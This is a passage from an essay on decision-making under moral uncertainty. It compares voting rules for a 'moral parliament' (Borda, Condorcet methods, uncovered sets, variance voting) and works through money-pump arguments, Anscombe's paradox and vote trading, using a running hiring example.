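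Their counterexample concerns a military commander who must take aid to a town through enemy territory. Each side has 100 soldiers. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, killing 10 civilians but no soldiers. She can bomb an ammunition factory, killing 10 engineers and leaving 90 soldiers alive on each side. She can avoid an early attack, leaving 75 alive on each side. Or she can arm her soldiers heavily, in which case 95 of them survive and all the enemy soldiers die. She then hears new arguments for the last theory in this table and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 5/20.

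| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | hospital, factory, no early attack, heavy arms |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, factory, no early attack |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, no early attack, factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | factory, no early attack, heavy arms, hospital |
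| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | no early attack, heavy arms, factory, hospital |

Before the change, the Simpson–Kramer method chooses heavy arms because its worst defeat, by 4/16, is the smallest. The worst defeat is by 6/16 for both the hospital and the factory, and by 8/16 for no early attack. After the change, heavy arms loses to no early attack by 8/20, while the factory's worst defeat is by only 2/20, so the method chooses the factory. The commander has become more confident in thoroughgoing non-consequentialism but now takes an option that the theory ranks below heavy arms.

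Under the Borda rule, the choice changes from the hospital, which that theory ranks last, to heavy arms, which it ranks second. The rule always satisfies Updating Consistency, because extra credence in a theory that ranks X above Y adds more to X's score than to Y's.

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, every Condorcet method has the same defect as the Simpson–Kramer method. With three, an increase in a theory's credence can't make the Simpson–Kramer winner worse by that theory's standards, so the objection gives Jason no reason to abandon the method when only three people apply. The defect also can't appear, however many options there are, if some option beats all the others before the change and some option does so afterwards. If X beat everything before and the theory that gained credence prefers X to Y, then X still beats Y, so Y can't be the option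 that now beats all the others.

### The uncovered set

The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that the Borda rule counts a move from first to second place as equal to a move from second to third, although a theory that only ranks options gives no basis for this. He also doubts that options can be assigned sizes in a natural way without letting irrelevant facts affect the verdict. If an option's size depended on how many physically different ways there were to perform it, a second lever would matter to Sophie again. If every option on the menu had the same size, the original problem would return.

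Tarsney prefers a Condorcet method that lets the agent choose any option in the uncovered set, which contains the options that no other option covers. Option X covers option Y when X beats Y, X beats everything that Y beats, and everything that beats X also beats Y. If no votes are tied, then for every rival, an uncovered option beats either that rival or something that beats it. An option that beats all the others is the only uncovered option, so Julia would order the retrial.

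In Jason's parliament, no candidate covers another. A beats B, but B beats C and A doesn't, so A doesn't cover B. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. Jason may therefore hire any of the three, which accurately describes the deadlock but doesn't help him decide.

Adding an inferior copy of an option doesn't change the uncovered set. If every theory ranks B's twin just below B, B covers the twin, and the set is still A, B and C. In the commander's case, the uncovered options are initially the hospital, the factory and heavy arms. After the change, the option "no early attack" replaces the factory. This is an improvement according to thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, which ranks "no early attack" first.

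Tarsney claims only that the rule *mostly* avoids the force of MacAskill's objection, and the qualification matters because the commander still has to choose a single option. If she uses a fixed tie-breaking rule to pick from the uncovered options, the two rules together form a Condorcet method with a single winner, so Moulin's theorem applies. Jason's choice also still depends on the menu. He may hire C while A is available, but if A withdraws, B is the only uncovered applicant.

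### Whether Arrow's condition asks too much

Maskin defends the Borda rule by arguing that Arrow's independence condition is stronger than necessary. The condition's main practical justification is that it prevents spoilers. In Maskin's example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 35% rank Kasich first, then Trump, then Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio first, then Kasich, then Trump. If voters name only their favourite, Trump wins because the 60% who prefer Kasich to him split their votes between Kasich and Rubio.

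Arrow's condition rules this out, but it also rules out reversals that Maskin considers reasonable. Suppose 45% of voters rank three options x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. The Borda rule picks x. If the 45% changed their ranking to x, y, z, the rule would pick y, even though no voter had changed their preference between x and y. Maskin argues that z's position is relevant evidence, because a voter who places something between x and y probably sees a larger gap between them than a voter who places them next to each other.

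Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The verdict on x and y must stay the same if every voter ranks those two in the same order as before and places the same number of options between them. This still prevents spoilers like Rubio. Maskin proves that the Borda rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies the weaker condition, accepts all rankings, treats voters equally and options equally, responds positively to added support, and meets a mild requirement about combining groups that agree. Delegates in a moral parliament have equal votes, so the proof can apply to them.

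The argument may explain why C wins in Jason's parliament while A is available. Consequentialism ranks A between C and B, so its 40 delegates each prefer C to B by two ranks, for a total of 80. The other 60 delegates each prefer B to C by one rank, for a total of 60. When A withdraws, the consequentialist delegates prefer C to B by only one rank, and C loses by 60 to 40. On Maskin's reading, A's application gave Jason evidence of how much consequentialism favours C over B.

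This reading works less well for theories than for voters. If a theory only ranks options, there is no underlying strength of preference to infer from its ranks. So if MacAskill and colleagues are right that Kant's ethics only ranks options, Tarsney's first objection is still unanswered for it. If a theory specifies how much better one option is than another, Jason can use that information directly instead of guessing from ranks.

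Maskin's inference also assumes that, before anyone knows which options will come up, every assignment of strengths to options is as likely as the same assignment with the options swapped. An agent who adopts a rule for a lifetime of varied decisions might reasonably accept this assumption, but it fails when someone designs the menu. Adding B's twin puts another rank between B and everything below B, but gives no evidence of how strongly any theory favours B. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, likewise warns that treating rank as a sign of intensity leads to "severe reliability issues".

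Maskin's framework also keeps the set of candidates fixed, and treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last. If every theory in Jason's parliament ranked A last, the Borda rule would pick B, with a score of 1.2 to C's 0.8. The weaker condition permits this change, because consequentialism would no longer rank A between C and B. So the argument gives Jason a reason to accept violations of Arrow's condition, but it doesn't make his choices consistent when someone withdraws.

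### Theories that say how much better an option is

Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that rankings alone don't contain enough information for satisfactory collective decisions. Many moral theories provide more than a ranking, even when their units of value can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two equally credible theories of this kind. The normalised columns in the table show the effect of a rule they call variance voting.

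| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 1, normalised | Theory 2, normalised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| Y | 9 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Z | 0 | 100 | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

The Borda rule declares a three-way tie, since the rankings are opposites. But Y is nearly the best option on both theories. To use this information, variance voting rescales each theory so that its scores are equally spread out:

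normalised score = (CW − mean CW) / standard deviation of CW

The agent then picks the option with the highest credence-weighted average score. Here the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the options on the menu, and Y wins. If all the options are equally good according to a theory, its scores need no rescaling because they don't affect the choice.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed giving every theory the same best score and the same worst score. This also selects Y, but it can give too much power to theories that divide options into just two classes. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose lowest possible score is for forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If Lockhart's rule covers all possible decisions, telling a lie is as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second. The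 agent then must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. Variance voting shrinks the absolutist theory's range because its scores are widely spread, with most at one extreme or the other.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that variance voting gives theories "equal say". They first measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest uniform set of scores, so a theory that scores every option the same has no influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so equalising the standard deviations equalises influence. They also measure influence by how much a small increase in a theory's credence improves the expected result by that theory's own standards, averaged over the ways credence might be divided. Equalising this second measure also leads to variance voting.

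With only two options, however, variance voting becomes a majority vote. Each theory's preferred option gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the difference between them is trivial or enormous according to that theory. Jason's three pairwise votes therefore still form a cycle, even if every theory specifies how much better each applicant is than the others. A rule that chooses one applicant from all three must again violate contraction consistency.

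Another difficulty arises when only some theories specify the size of the gaps between options. MacAskill and colleagues first considered combining the theories that share a scale, then using the Borda rule to combine the result with the theories that only rank. Suppose an agent has 4/9 credence in a theory that merely ranks three options X, Y, Z. She has 2/9 in a second theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a third that scores them 0, 10 and 20 on the same scale. The second and third theories together favour Z and have 5/9 of the credence, so Z wins. If she drops the second theory and raises the others in proportion, the first has 4/7 and X wins. Including the second theory therefore makes Z win, even though that theory ranks X first.

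This violates Updating Consistency, so MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to combine all the theories in a single step. They convert the merely ordinal theories' rankings into Borda scores and give these scores the same variance as the other theories' scores. They count this as another reason to prefer the Borda rule, since Condorcet methods don't produce scores that can be combined this way. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, points out that theories differ in many more ways than this two-way split suggests. Some just divide options into permissible and impermissible, while others have several dimensions of value or allow infinite values. He tentatively defends combining theories in stages as the "least bad" approach.

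### Scoring against the menu or against everything

The Borda rule and variance voting can each score options narrowly or broadly. Narrow scoring compares each option only with the others on the menu, as in the examples with Jason. Broad scoring compares each option with every conceivable option, and the agent then chooses the highest-scoring one available. Under broad scoring, an option's score doesn't change when another is added to the menu or removed from it, so the agent's choices satisfy contraction consistency and can't form cycles.

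This consistency requires overruling majorities. If C has a higher broad score than B, Jason hires C even when those two are the only applicants and 60 of his 100 delegates prefer B. Any method that gives all three applicants a fixed ranking without ties has to overrule at least one of the three majorities in the cycle.

In practice, nobody knows how to calculate broad scores. To apply the broad Borda rule, Jason would need to know what share of all conceivable options each theory ranks below hiring C. He would also need to assign those options sizes, and Tarsney doubts that there is a natural way to do this even for a short menu. MacAskill and colleagues add that narrow scoring works better with theories on which some options are incomparable. They tentatively choose narrow scoring but accept that someone who finds contraction consistency compelling could reasonably choose broad scoring.

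The philosopher Andrew Sepielli raised an objection to Lockhart's rule that also applies to narrow variance voting. Under a narrow rule, the difference between two options can count equally on two theories in one decision and unequally in the next, only because the menu has changed. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their rule is a way to decide when the theories can't be compared, not an account of how they really compare. If there are facts about on which theory the decision matters more, a rule that ignores them is harder to defend.

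They also reject two common arguments for contraction consistency. One is that violating it in elections gives voters opportunities to gain by misreporting their preferences. If virtue theory's ranking of Jason's applicants were misreported as B, A, C, the Borda rule would choose B, the theory's real second choice, instead of C, its last. But Jason already knows what virtue theory implies, so he would only deceive himself by misreporting it. This reply is convincing when an agent applies her theories directly. It is weaker for a parliament whose delegates bargain and vote strategically, as Newberry and Ord's version allows.

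The other argument is that a money pump could exploit an agent who violates contraction consistency. MacAskill and colleagues doubt such arguments, but Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that both the Borda rule and variance normalisation can prescribe a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the agent has any credence in.

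## How a cycle can be turned into a sure moral loss

A money pump is a series of choices, each permitted by an agent's decision rule, that leaves her with something worse than she could have had. The philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues published the first example in 1955, and Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more, so she pays the dean $20 to switch. She then pays another $20 for an associate professorship at $5,500, which she prefers because it has more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate one, so she pays a third $20 and gets back the original contract. She has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the offers.

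In the moral version, the agent ends up with something worse according to every theory she has any credence in. Some authors call this a value pump. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman used one in 2014 to argue against My Favourite Option, the rule of doing whatever is most likely to be right. This rule can produce a cycle, so an agent who follows it may accept a series of swaps that takes her back to where she began, minus something small that is valuable according to all her theories. Gustafsson and Torpman preferred My Favourite Theory, which produces no cycle as long as the favourite theory's own ranking is transitive. Gustafsson later argued that even without a cycle, My Favourite Theory can lead to an outcome that is worse according to every theory.

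The same argument applies to a parliament that votes on pairs, where My Favourite Option and majority voting agree. Suppose Jason has provisionally chosen applicant A and has told only a recruiter. She offers him three swaps in turn and charges £50 for the last one. He takes the money from a company fund for employees in hardship. On all three of his theories, the loss to the fund makes the outcome slightly worse. But on virtue theory and consequentialism, the loss matters less than hiring A instead of B.

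| Offer | In favour | Against | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace A with C | Non-consequentialism, consequentialism | Virtue theory | 70 to 30 |
| Replace C with B | Virtue theory, non-consequentialism | Consequentialism | 60 to 40 |
| Replace B with A, for £50 | Virtue theory, consequentialism | Non-consequentialism | 70 to 30 |

Jason ends up hiring A with £50 less in the fund. All 100 delegates rank this result (A−) below A, which he had at the start. If the recruiter had offered the three swaps as a single package, the delegates would have compared A with A− and refused unanimously.

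She can now start again. The £50 is gone whoever gets the job, so it doesn't affect the next round of votes, and C still beats A by 70 to 30. Each further circuit costs another £50, until the fund is so low that the next £50 matters more under virtue theory or consequentialism than who gets the job. The loss can recur only if Jason bears it whatever he does next. If the £50 came out of A's wages instead, each circuit would make hiring A less attractive without affecting the case for B, and eventually B would win the third vote.

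### What the pump needs

The delegates must treat each swap as a separate question and ignore options they have already given up. When they compare B with A−, it makes no difference that Jason once had A for nothing. Gustafsson states this as the principle of Decision-Tree Separability, under which the choices that are rational at a given point depend only on the options the agent can still reach from there.

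Jason must also be able to change his mind without this being wrong in itself. If he had already promised A the job, the swap to C might be wrong under non-consequentialism because it would break the promise. Someone could try to defend cyclic preferences in general this way, by saying that A− is a different and worse outcome when the agent could have kept A. Gustafsson replies that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Without a limit of this kind, any series of choices would count as consistent if its outcomes were described finely enough. But breaking a promise does make an outcome different by this test, because many moral theories give weight to promises. The pump therefore works best on choices that are still private or provisional.

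The sacrifice has to be small enough that each majority still votes for its swap. Gustafsson assumes that an agent who prefers X to Y would still prefer X if it came with some sufficiently small loss. This is plausible for most preferences about money, but less so for a theory with absolute prohibitions. Suppose virtue theory held that taking any amount from the hardship fund was worse than hiring the wrong person. Its 30 delegates would then oppose the third swap, which would fail by 60 to 40. The recruiter could avoid this by charging for the first swap instead, because the other two theories outvote virtue theory there anyway.

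Each theory is on the losing side of one of the three votes, so a single uncompromising theory can't protect the parliament from the pump. Two uncompromising theories could, because every majority would include at least one of them. A voting threshold of more than two thirds would also stop this pump, but it wouldn't stop every pump built on a longer cycle.

The loss must also be bad on every theory. If nothing like the hardship fund mattered on all of Jason's theories, the recruiter could combine several small losses, each bad on one theory and neutral on the others.

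Finally, the offers have to come in a suitable order, but nobody needs to arrange this. Suppose Jason can reconsider his choice every week, and each time one of the other two applicants, picked at random, is available as a replacement. Whichever applicant he currently has, his parliament will accept one of the others and reject the remaining one. On average it accepts a swap every two weeks, always in the direction from A to C to B and back to A, so he completes a circuit about every six weeks. If each swap uses £10 of the company's money, and all his theories count this as slightly bad, he wastes £30 per circuit without anyone trying to exploit him.

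### Delegates who know what is coming

Someone who knows more than her victim can exploit almost anyone, so we learn little about the victim's preferences from a pump that relies on ignorance. Suppose Jason knows in advance which swaps the recruiter will offer.

Jason can still end up with A− even if he makes a plan at the start. Suppose he uses Tarsney's rule, which permits any option in the uncovered set. A covers A−, so the rule excludes A− and permits A, B and C. Jason plans to accept the first two swaps and stop at B. But when the third offer arrives, A is no longer available and A− beats B by 70 to 30, so the rule now requires him to pay for the swap. Gustafsson calls this way of deciding naive choice, because the agent picks a plan without considering whether she will later depart from it.

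Backward induction avoids this mistake. The delegates work out the last choice first and reason back to the present one. If they held B, they would swap it for A− by 70 to 30, so if they held C, accepting B would mean ending up with A−. The delegates who prefer C to A also prefer it to A with £50 missing, so C beats A− by 70 to 30 and they would refuse the second swap. The first swap is therefore a choice between keeping A and ending up with C, and C wins by 70 to 30. Jason makes one swap, pays nothing and hires C. This is worse than hiring A according to virtue theory, but better according to the other two theories.

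Many philosophers took this to show that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, found a pump that works even on those who have foresight. The recruiter still makes three offers, but if Jason refuses one, she repeats it. He will accept the last offer because it will always be an applicant who beats his current choice.

If Jason accepts the first offer, he will hold C and be offered B. If he accepts B, he will end up with A−. If he refuses, the recruiter will offer B again and he will end up with B. A− beats B, so he would accept. If he refuses the first offer, he will keep A and be offered C again. He will end up with B if he accepts and C if he refuses. B beats C, so he would accept. The first vote is therefore between A− and B. A− wins by 70 to 30, so Jason makes all three swaps.

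This reasoning depends on how Jason would vote after a mistake. If backward induction is right, refusing the first offer is a mistake, and an agent who had made one mistake might expect to make others. Gustafsson describes how such doubts can block the pump. Suppose the delegates expect that if they accepted the first offer, they would later make a mistake and end up with C. They would then refuse the offer by 60 to 40 to get B. Because accepting would itself be a mistake, they could consistently expect another to follow.

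### Paying to stop the offers

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem by reversing the order of the offers and making every acceptance final. Jason starts with A. The recruiter first offers to leave him alone if he pays her £50. If he refuses, she offers to replace A with B, and if he refuses that too, she offers to replace A with C. He knows all this in advance.

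| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing leads to | Vote to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep A for £50 | A− | B | 70 to 30 |
| 2. Replace A with B | B | C | 60 to 40 |
| 3. Replace A with C | C | A | 70 to 30 |

The delegates reason from the bottom of the table up. At the third offer, they would take C. At the second, refusing B would therefore mean getting C, so they would take B. At the first, refusing to pay would mean getting B, so they pay.

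Jason could have hired A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Every delegate prefers that result to A−, and every delegate knows it is possible. But the virtue delegates, who want A most, can't count on the others to refuse C at the end. They vote to pay because the alternative is B. The consequentialists would accept C if it were offered, but they know the parliament would choose B before then, and they rank B last.

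A plan specifies what to choose at every decision point that may be reached. It is dominated if there is another available plan that every theory with positive credence ranks higher. Paying at once is dominated because refusing every offer is better on all three theories. The parliament chooses to pay at once even though its delegates have full information and vote sincerely at every stage.

The argument needs only a weak assumption about Jason's future choices, because every acceptance ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume that at any point he can reach without a mistake, he chooses rationally and expects to do so at later points of that kind. For the parliament, a mistake is a choice against its majority.

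Suppose Jason could reach the third offer without making a mistake. He would take C there, and he would know this when considering B. His majority prefers B to C, so refusing B would be a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. He therefore can't reach the third offer without a mistake. Now suppose he could reach the second offer without one. Refusing B there would lead to the third offer, so it must be a mistake, and he would take B. He would know this when considering A−, which his majority prefers to B, so refusing A− would be a mistake, and this again contradicts the supposition. So he can't refuse the first offer without a mistake, whatever he might do after one.

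Adding more offers raises the price. Suppose the recruiter plans to make six offers in turn: A for £300, B for £250, C for £200, A for £150, B for £100 and C for £50. Each offer costs £50 more than the next, but a majority prefers its applicant to the next one. The delegates reason back from the end, take the first offer and pay £300 to hire A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer series in which the price falls by one cent at a time and the agent's first acceptance costs just over a million dollars. The series works as long as one more cent never reverses a preference, however much the agent has already agreed to pay.

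Changing the voting rule often makes no difference, because delegates who look ahead compare only two results at each offer. Between two results, the Simpson–Kramer method, Tarsney's uncovered set, and narrowly scored versions of the Borda rule and variance voting all agree with the majority, so a parliament using any of them this way would pay the £50. Broad scoring, which can't produce a cycle, would avoid the loss.

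### Ahmed's reply

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that arguments of this kind succeed, and they cite the reply in Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016). Ahmed proposes that a person with cyclic preferences can protect herself by what he calls self-regulation. As Gustafsson explains the rule, the person first identifies the results she would be willing to choose if she could pick any result directly. She then avoids, if she can, any choice that could lead, through later choices she considers permissible, to any other result.

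If Jason could pick directly from A, A−, B and C, he would never pick A−, because A is better on every theory. Self-regulation therefore requires him to refuse to pay the recruiter. She then offers B. He would have been willing to choose any of the remaining results directly, so the rule allows the delegates to accept B, which they do by 60 to 40. Jason keeps his £50 and hires B. This plan isn't dominated, because non-consequentialism ranks B first.

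But 70 of his 100 delegates consider hiring B worse than paying the £50, and they know that refusing will lead to B. To follow Ahmed's rule, Jason has to overrule them at the first vote. This is close to Gustafsson's main objection. He argues that the proof from minimal assumptions also applies to self-regulators, so an agent with these preferences makes a mistake if she refuses the first offer.

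According to Gustafsson, Ahmed has two answers. The first is that self-regulators still avoid exploitation, even if backward induction shows that they are irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because he wants to know whether cyclic preferences are rational, not whether people who have them lose money. The second is that an agent should take her later choices as given and choose an option whose result she would have picked from all the results available to her at the start. Gustafsson objects that this is almost the same as self-regulation, so it assumes what Ahmed needs to prove.

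Ahmed's first answer is more relevant to a moral parliament than Gustafsson allows, because someone designing a decision procedure may care more about avoiding dominated plans than about whether majority preferences are rational. In the recruiter's three-offer scheme, self-regulation avoids a dominated plan, but it does so by adding a rule that can override the majority. It therefore doesn't show that majority voting with foresight is safe. If MacAskill and colleagues want to use Ahmed's reply to defend a voting rule, they also have to defend the extra rule.

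The extra rule also doesn't always work. Gustafsson constructs a pump for self-regulators, and in Jason's parliament its first vote is unanimous. Suppose Jason has decided to hold a fair draw between A, B and C. For £50, the recruiter will let the draw stand. If he refuses, she will wait for the result and then offer, for £100, the applicant whom a majority prefers to the winner. She will offer C if A wins, A if B wins and B if C wins. Assume that £100 is still too little to change any majority.

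The delegates would accept whichever offer came after the draw. Refusing to pay £50 therefore leaves each applicant with a one-third chance of the job and £100 missing from the fund. Paying leaves each with the same chance and only £50 missing, so all 100 delegates vote to pay. Jason could have given the applicants the same chances without spending anything by refusing both offers. Self-regulation forbids a choice only if the agent can avoid results she wouldn't have picked directly. Paying and refusing to pay both lead to such a result here, so self-regulation allows him to pay.

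The philosopher John Cantwell gives a simpler case that works without an exploiter. Suppose Jason must hire through one of three agencies and can't switch once he has picked one. The first offers B for free or A for £50. The second offers C for free or B for £50. The third offers A for free or C for £50. Whichever agency he picks, a majority votes to pay the £50, and he could have hired the same person for free through another agency. Self-regulation doesn't help him either, because all three agencies lead to a result he wouldn't have picked directly.

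Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't consider Cantwell's case a convincing exploitation scheme. It isn't clear that anyone profits from it, and the agent may end up with something she prefers to what she had at the start. Gustafsson adds that ending up with less than one could have had doesn't by itself show irrationality, since agents with rational preferences can do so when they face an infinite series of trades. These points matter less in Jason's case, because he faces only two choices and every one of his theories ranks the result below another that he could have reached. Whether a recruiter gets the £50 or it is wasted makes little difference to that complaint.

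### Irrationality or practical risk

Gustafsson uses money pumps to test whether preferences are rational. He holds that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He argues that if an agent's preferences would force her to do this in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Otherwise, whether she was rational would depend on which situations she happened to face. On this view, it doesn't matter how unlikely anyone is to meet a recruiter like Jason's.

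Others are more cautious. Rabinowicz questioned in 2000 whether exploitability must prove irrationality, and his later paper with Gustafsson leaves the question open. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses the objection that a person may be able to escape exploitation while her preferences remain just as irrational. If she can, being exploitable is not the same as being irrational. Levy argues that versions of the standard objections also apply to a newer pump that was designed to avoid them.

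Someone might also defend Jason's decision to pay. He can't make his parliament refuse C at the third offer, so keeping A for free isn't really an option, and a majority prefers A− to B. Gustafsson accepts that paying is rational given those preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their cyclic structure is why Jason can't rely on his later votes.

In a moral parliament, the cycle comes from the voting rule, since each theory's ranking is transitive. This gives Jason a defence that a person with cyclic tastes lacks. The philosopher Brian Hedden compares the victim of a money pump to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both get a result they like less than if they had cooperated. Even so, neither player is usually considered irrational. Gustafsson replies that the players want different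 things, whereas the earlier and later selves of one agent have the same preferences and should be able to coordinate.

Jason's case has features of both. His parliament has the same majority preferences at every stage, but the delegates who form those majorities want different things. Three people with these rankings on a hiring committee could lose the £50 in the same way without any of them being irrational.

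But Jason is one person using the committee to decide what he ought to do. Jane could hardly justify ordering the foie gras, which was worse on one of her views and better on none. MacAskill and colleagues say that the options in a decision can be whole plans of action. If the same reasoning applies to plans, Jason can hardly justify a plan that all his theories rank below another available plan. This objection holds even if being exploitable doesn't generally prove that an agent is irrational. It counts against letting majority votes settle each step when the agent can see where the steps lead.

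The practical risk depends on who makes the offers and what they know. Etchart doubted this risk in 2002 because most people wouldn't do to others what they wouldn't like done to themselves, and because competition between exploiters would drive down the price. Gustafsson replies that some exploiters have no such scruples, and that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit but not prevent the victims' losses. An exploiter needs to know only which applicant wins each pairwise vote. She could learn that without knowing Jason's credences, by making offers and watching what he accepts.

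To exploit a parliament that looks ahead, she must also make her later offers believable. If Jason thought she might leave after he refused to pay, he would see some chance of keeping A for free. But if the fee is small, paying it can be worthwhile even when the threat is doubtful. Suppose that, according to both virtue theory and consequentialism, hiring B instead of A is as bad as losing £5,000 from the hardship fund. Their 70 delegates would then vote to pay £50 whenever they thought refusing had more than a 1% chance of leading to B.

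## How separate votes can make every theory worse off without a cycle

The recruiter could exploit Jason's parliament only because its majorities formed a cycle over the three applicants. A rule that never produced cycles would stop her, but it wouldn't rule out dominated plans. A parliament can choose a dominated plan just by passing a few unrelated motions, each by a clear majority. Even My Favourite Theory can lead to one when the agent expects her credences to change.

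### Three motions that each pass

Suppose Jason now has equal credence in his three theories and is considering three changes at his company. Managers could dismiss staff by email, which is callous according to virtue theory. They could secretly read employees' messages, which violates privacy according to non-consequentialism. The company could refuse a tobacco firm's donation to the hardship fund, which is a serious loss according to consequentialism. Each change is a slight improvement according to the other two theories. The table shows how much each change raises or lowers the choiceworthiness of Jason's conduct, in each theory's own units.

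| Motion | Virtue theory | Non-consequentialism | Consequentialism | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss staff by email | −3 | +1 | +1 | passes, two to one |
| Read employees' messages | +1 | −3 | +1 | passes, two to one |
| Refuse the donation | +1 | +1 | −3 | passes, two to one |
| All three together | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

If Jason puts the motions to his parliament separately, all three pass and every theory ends at −1, whereas rejecting all three would have left every theory at 0. He therefore follows a dominated plan, even though each vote has only two options and so can't contain a cycle.

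This result doesn't require an exchange rate between theories, because each total adds scores from only one theory's column. Multiplying all of virtue theory's scores by a thousand would still leave its total below zero. The result doesn't require equal credences either, since any two theories still outvote the third with Jason's original credences of 30%, 30% and 40%. The example does assume that each change has the same value whether or not the others go ahead.

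Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament handling narrow decisions separately can make a sequence of choices that is dominated by another sequence. This happens because a theory's share of delegates depends only on its credence, which is also what protects the parliament from fanaticism. The virtue delegates have a third of the votes on dismissals, which matter a great deal to them, and a third on the donation, which matters much less. When the votes are separate, these delegates can't concede one to win the other, even if every theory would gain from the exchange.

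The danger shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together, and it disappears if a single decision covers everything. But Newberry and Ord concede that such a decision would be too complex to give much practical guidance.

### Why large majorities are not enough

Political scientists call a milder version of this problem Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three proposals. Two voters support all three proposals, and each of the other three voters supports a different one. Every proposal passes by three to two, but those other three voters each oppose two of the three proposals. A majority would therefore prefer rejecting all three proposals to passing all three.

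In that example each issue matters equally, and two voters get everything they want. When issues matter equally, separate votes can't leave everyone worse off. The winning side on each issue has at least half the votes, so voters on average get their way on at least half the issues, and some voter must do at least that well. The same is true if some issues matter more than others but all the voters agree on how important each one is. Separate votes can make every theory worse off only when the theories disagree about which decisions matter most, as Jason's do.

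Requiring a larger majority for each motion offers little protection. Suppose Jason had ten equally probable theories and faced ten motions, each making a different theory worse off by 10 and the other nine better off by 1. Every motion would pass with 90% of the vote, and together they would leave every theory worse off by 1. Requiring unanimity would block these motions, but it would also block some packages that benefit every theory. If each of three motions made a different one of Jason's three theories worse off by 1 and the other two better off by 3, passing all three would make every theory better off by 5, but the theory that each motion harmed would veto it.

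A safer test accounts for how much each motion matters. An older result, Wagner's Rule of Three-Fourths, is that Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the majorities average at least three quarters. Baharav and colleagues extend the rule to voters who weight the issues differently. Each voter distributes the same total weight among the issues, and the paradox can't occur if the winning positions receive at least three quarters of all the weight. If more than half the voters got less than half of what mattered to them, the overall share would fall below three quarters, even if everyone else got everything they wanted.

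In Jason's original example, each theory puts 60% of its weight on the motion it opposes, so the winning positions receive only 40% of the weight. In the example with ten theories, they receive about 47%, despite the 90% majorities. Jason could run this test without comparing the theories' units, but he would need to know in advance which motions would come up. Passing the test would show only that no majority prefers the exact opposite package. A majority might still prefer some other combination.

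### The cycle Jason never sees

None of the three votes contains a cycle, but the majority preferences among the possible packages do. Two of the three theories prefer adding dismissal by email to making no changes. Two then favour adding the secret reading of messages, and two favour adding the refusal of the donation. But all three theories prefer making no changes to making all three.

Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* shows that there must be a cycle whenever a majority prefers some other package to the package of winning positions. Miller assumes that a voter's preference on one issue doesn't depend on how the others are decided. A chain of majority preferences then leads from the winning package down to every other package, so a majority preference for any of them over the winning package completes a cycle. Miller reports that the economist Claude Hillinger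 published a three-issue example in 1971 in which every voter rejected the package of majority positions. Hillinger thought the majority preferences in it were transitive because he hadn't compared all the packages.

Jason's delegates can therefore vote on separate motions for years without a cycle and still leave him with a dominated package. He could ask them to vote on whole packages instead, but then their majority preferences would cycle.

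### Trading votes can also hurt everyone

Perhaps the delegates could trade votes to avoid the loss. The virtue delegates could vote against the secret reading of messages if the non-consequentialist delegates voted against dismissal by email. Both motions would fail and only the refusal of the donation would pass. Virtue theory and non-consequentialism would each rise from −1 to +1, but consequentialism would fall from −1 to −3.

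Political scientists long disagreed about whether such trades are beneficial. Many condemned them as a way to frustrate the majority, while James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that trading lets voters express how much they care about each issue. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) tried to reconcile the two views. They showed that a trade benefits the people who make it but can harm everyone else. Occasional trades are probably beneficial overall, but if everyone trades, everyone can end up worse off.

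For example, suppose each pair of theories in Jason's parliament can make one trade, involving two motions that no other trade affects. Each partner gains 3 by winning a motion it would have lost, and loses 2 on a motion it would have won. The third theory would have won both motions without the trade, so it loses 2 on each.

Every trade therefore makes each partner better off by 1 and the third theory worse off by 4. Each theory takes part in two trades and is made worse off by the other, so it ends at 1 + 1 − 4 = −2. The delegates would have done better to vote sincerely. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox also arises when decisions require unanimity.

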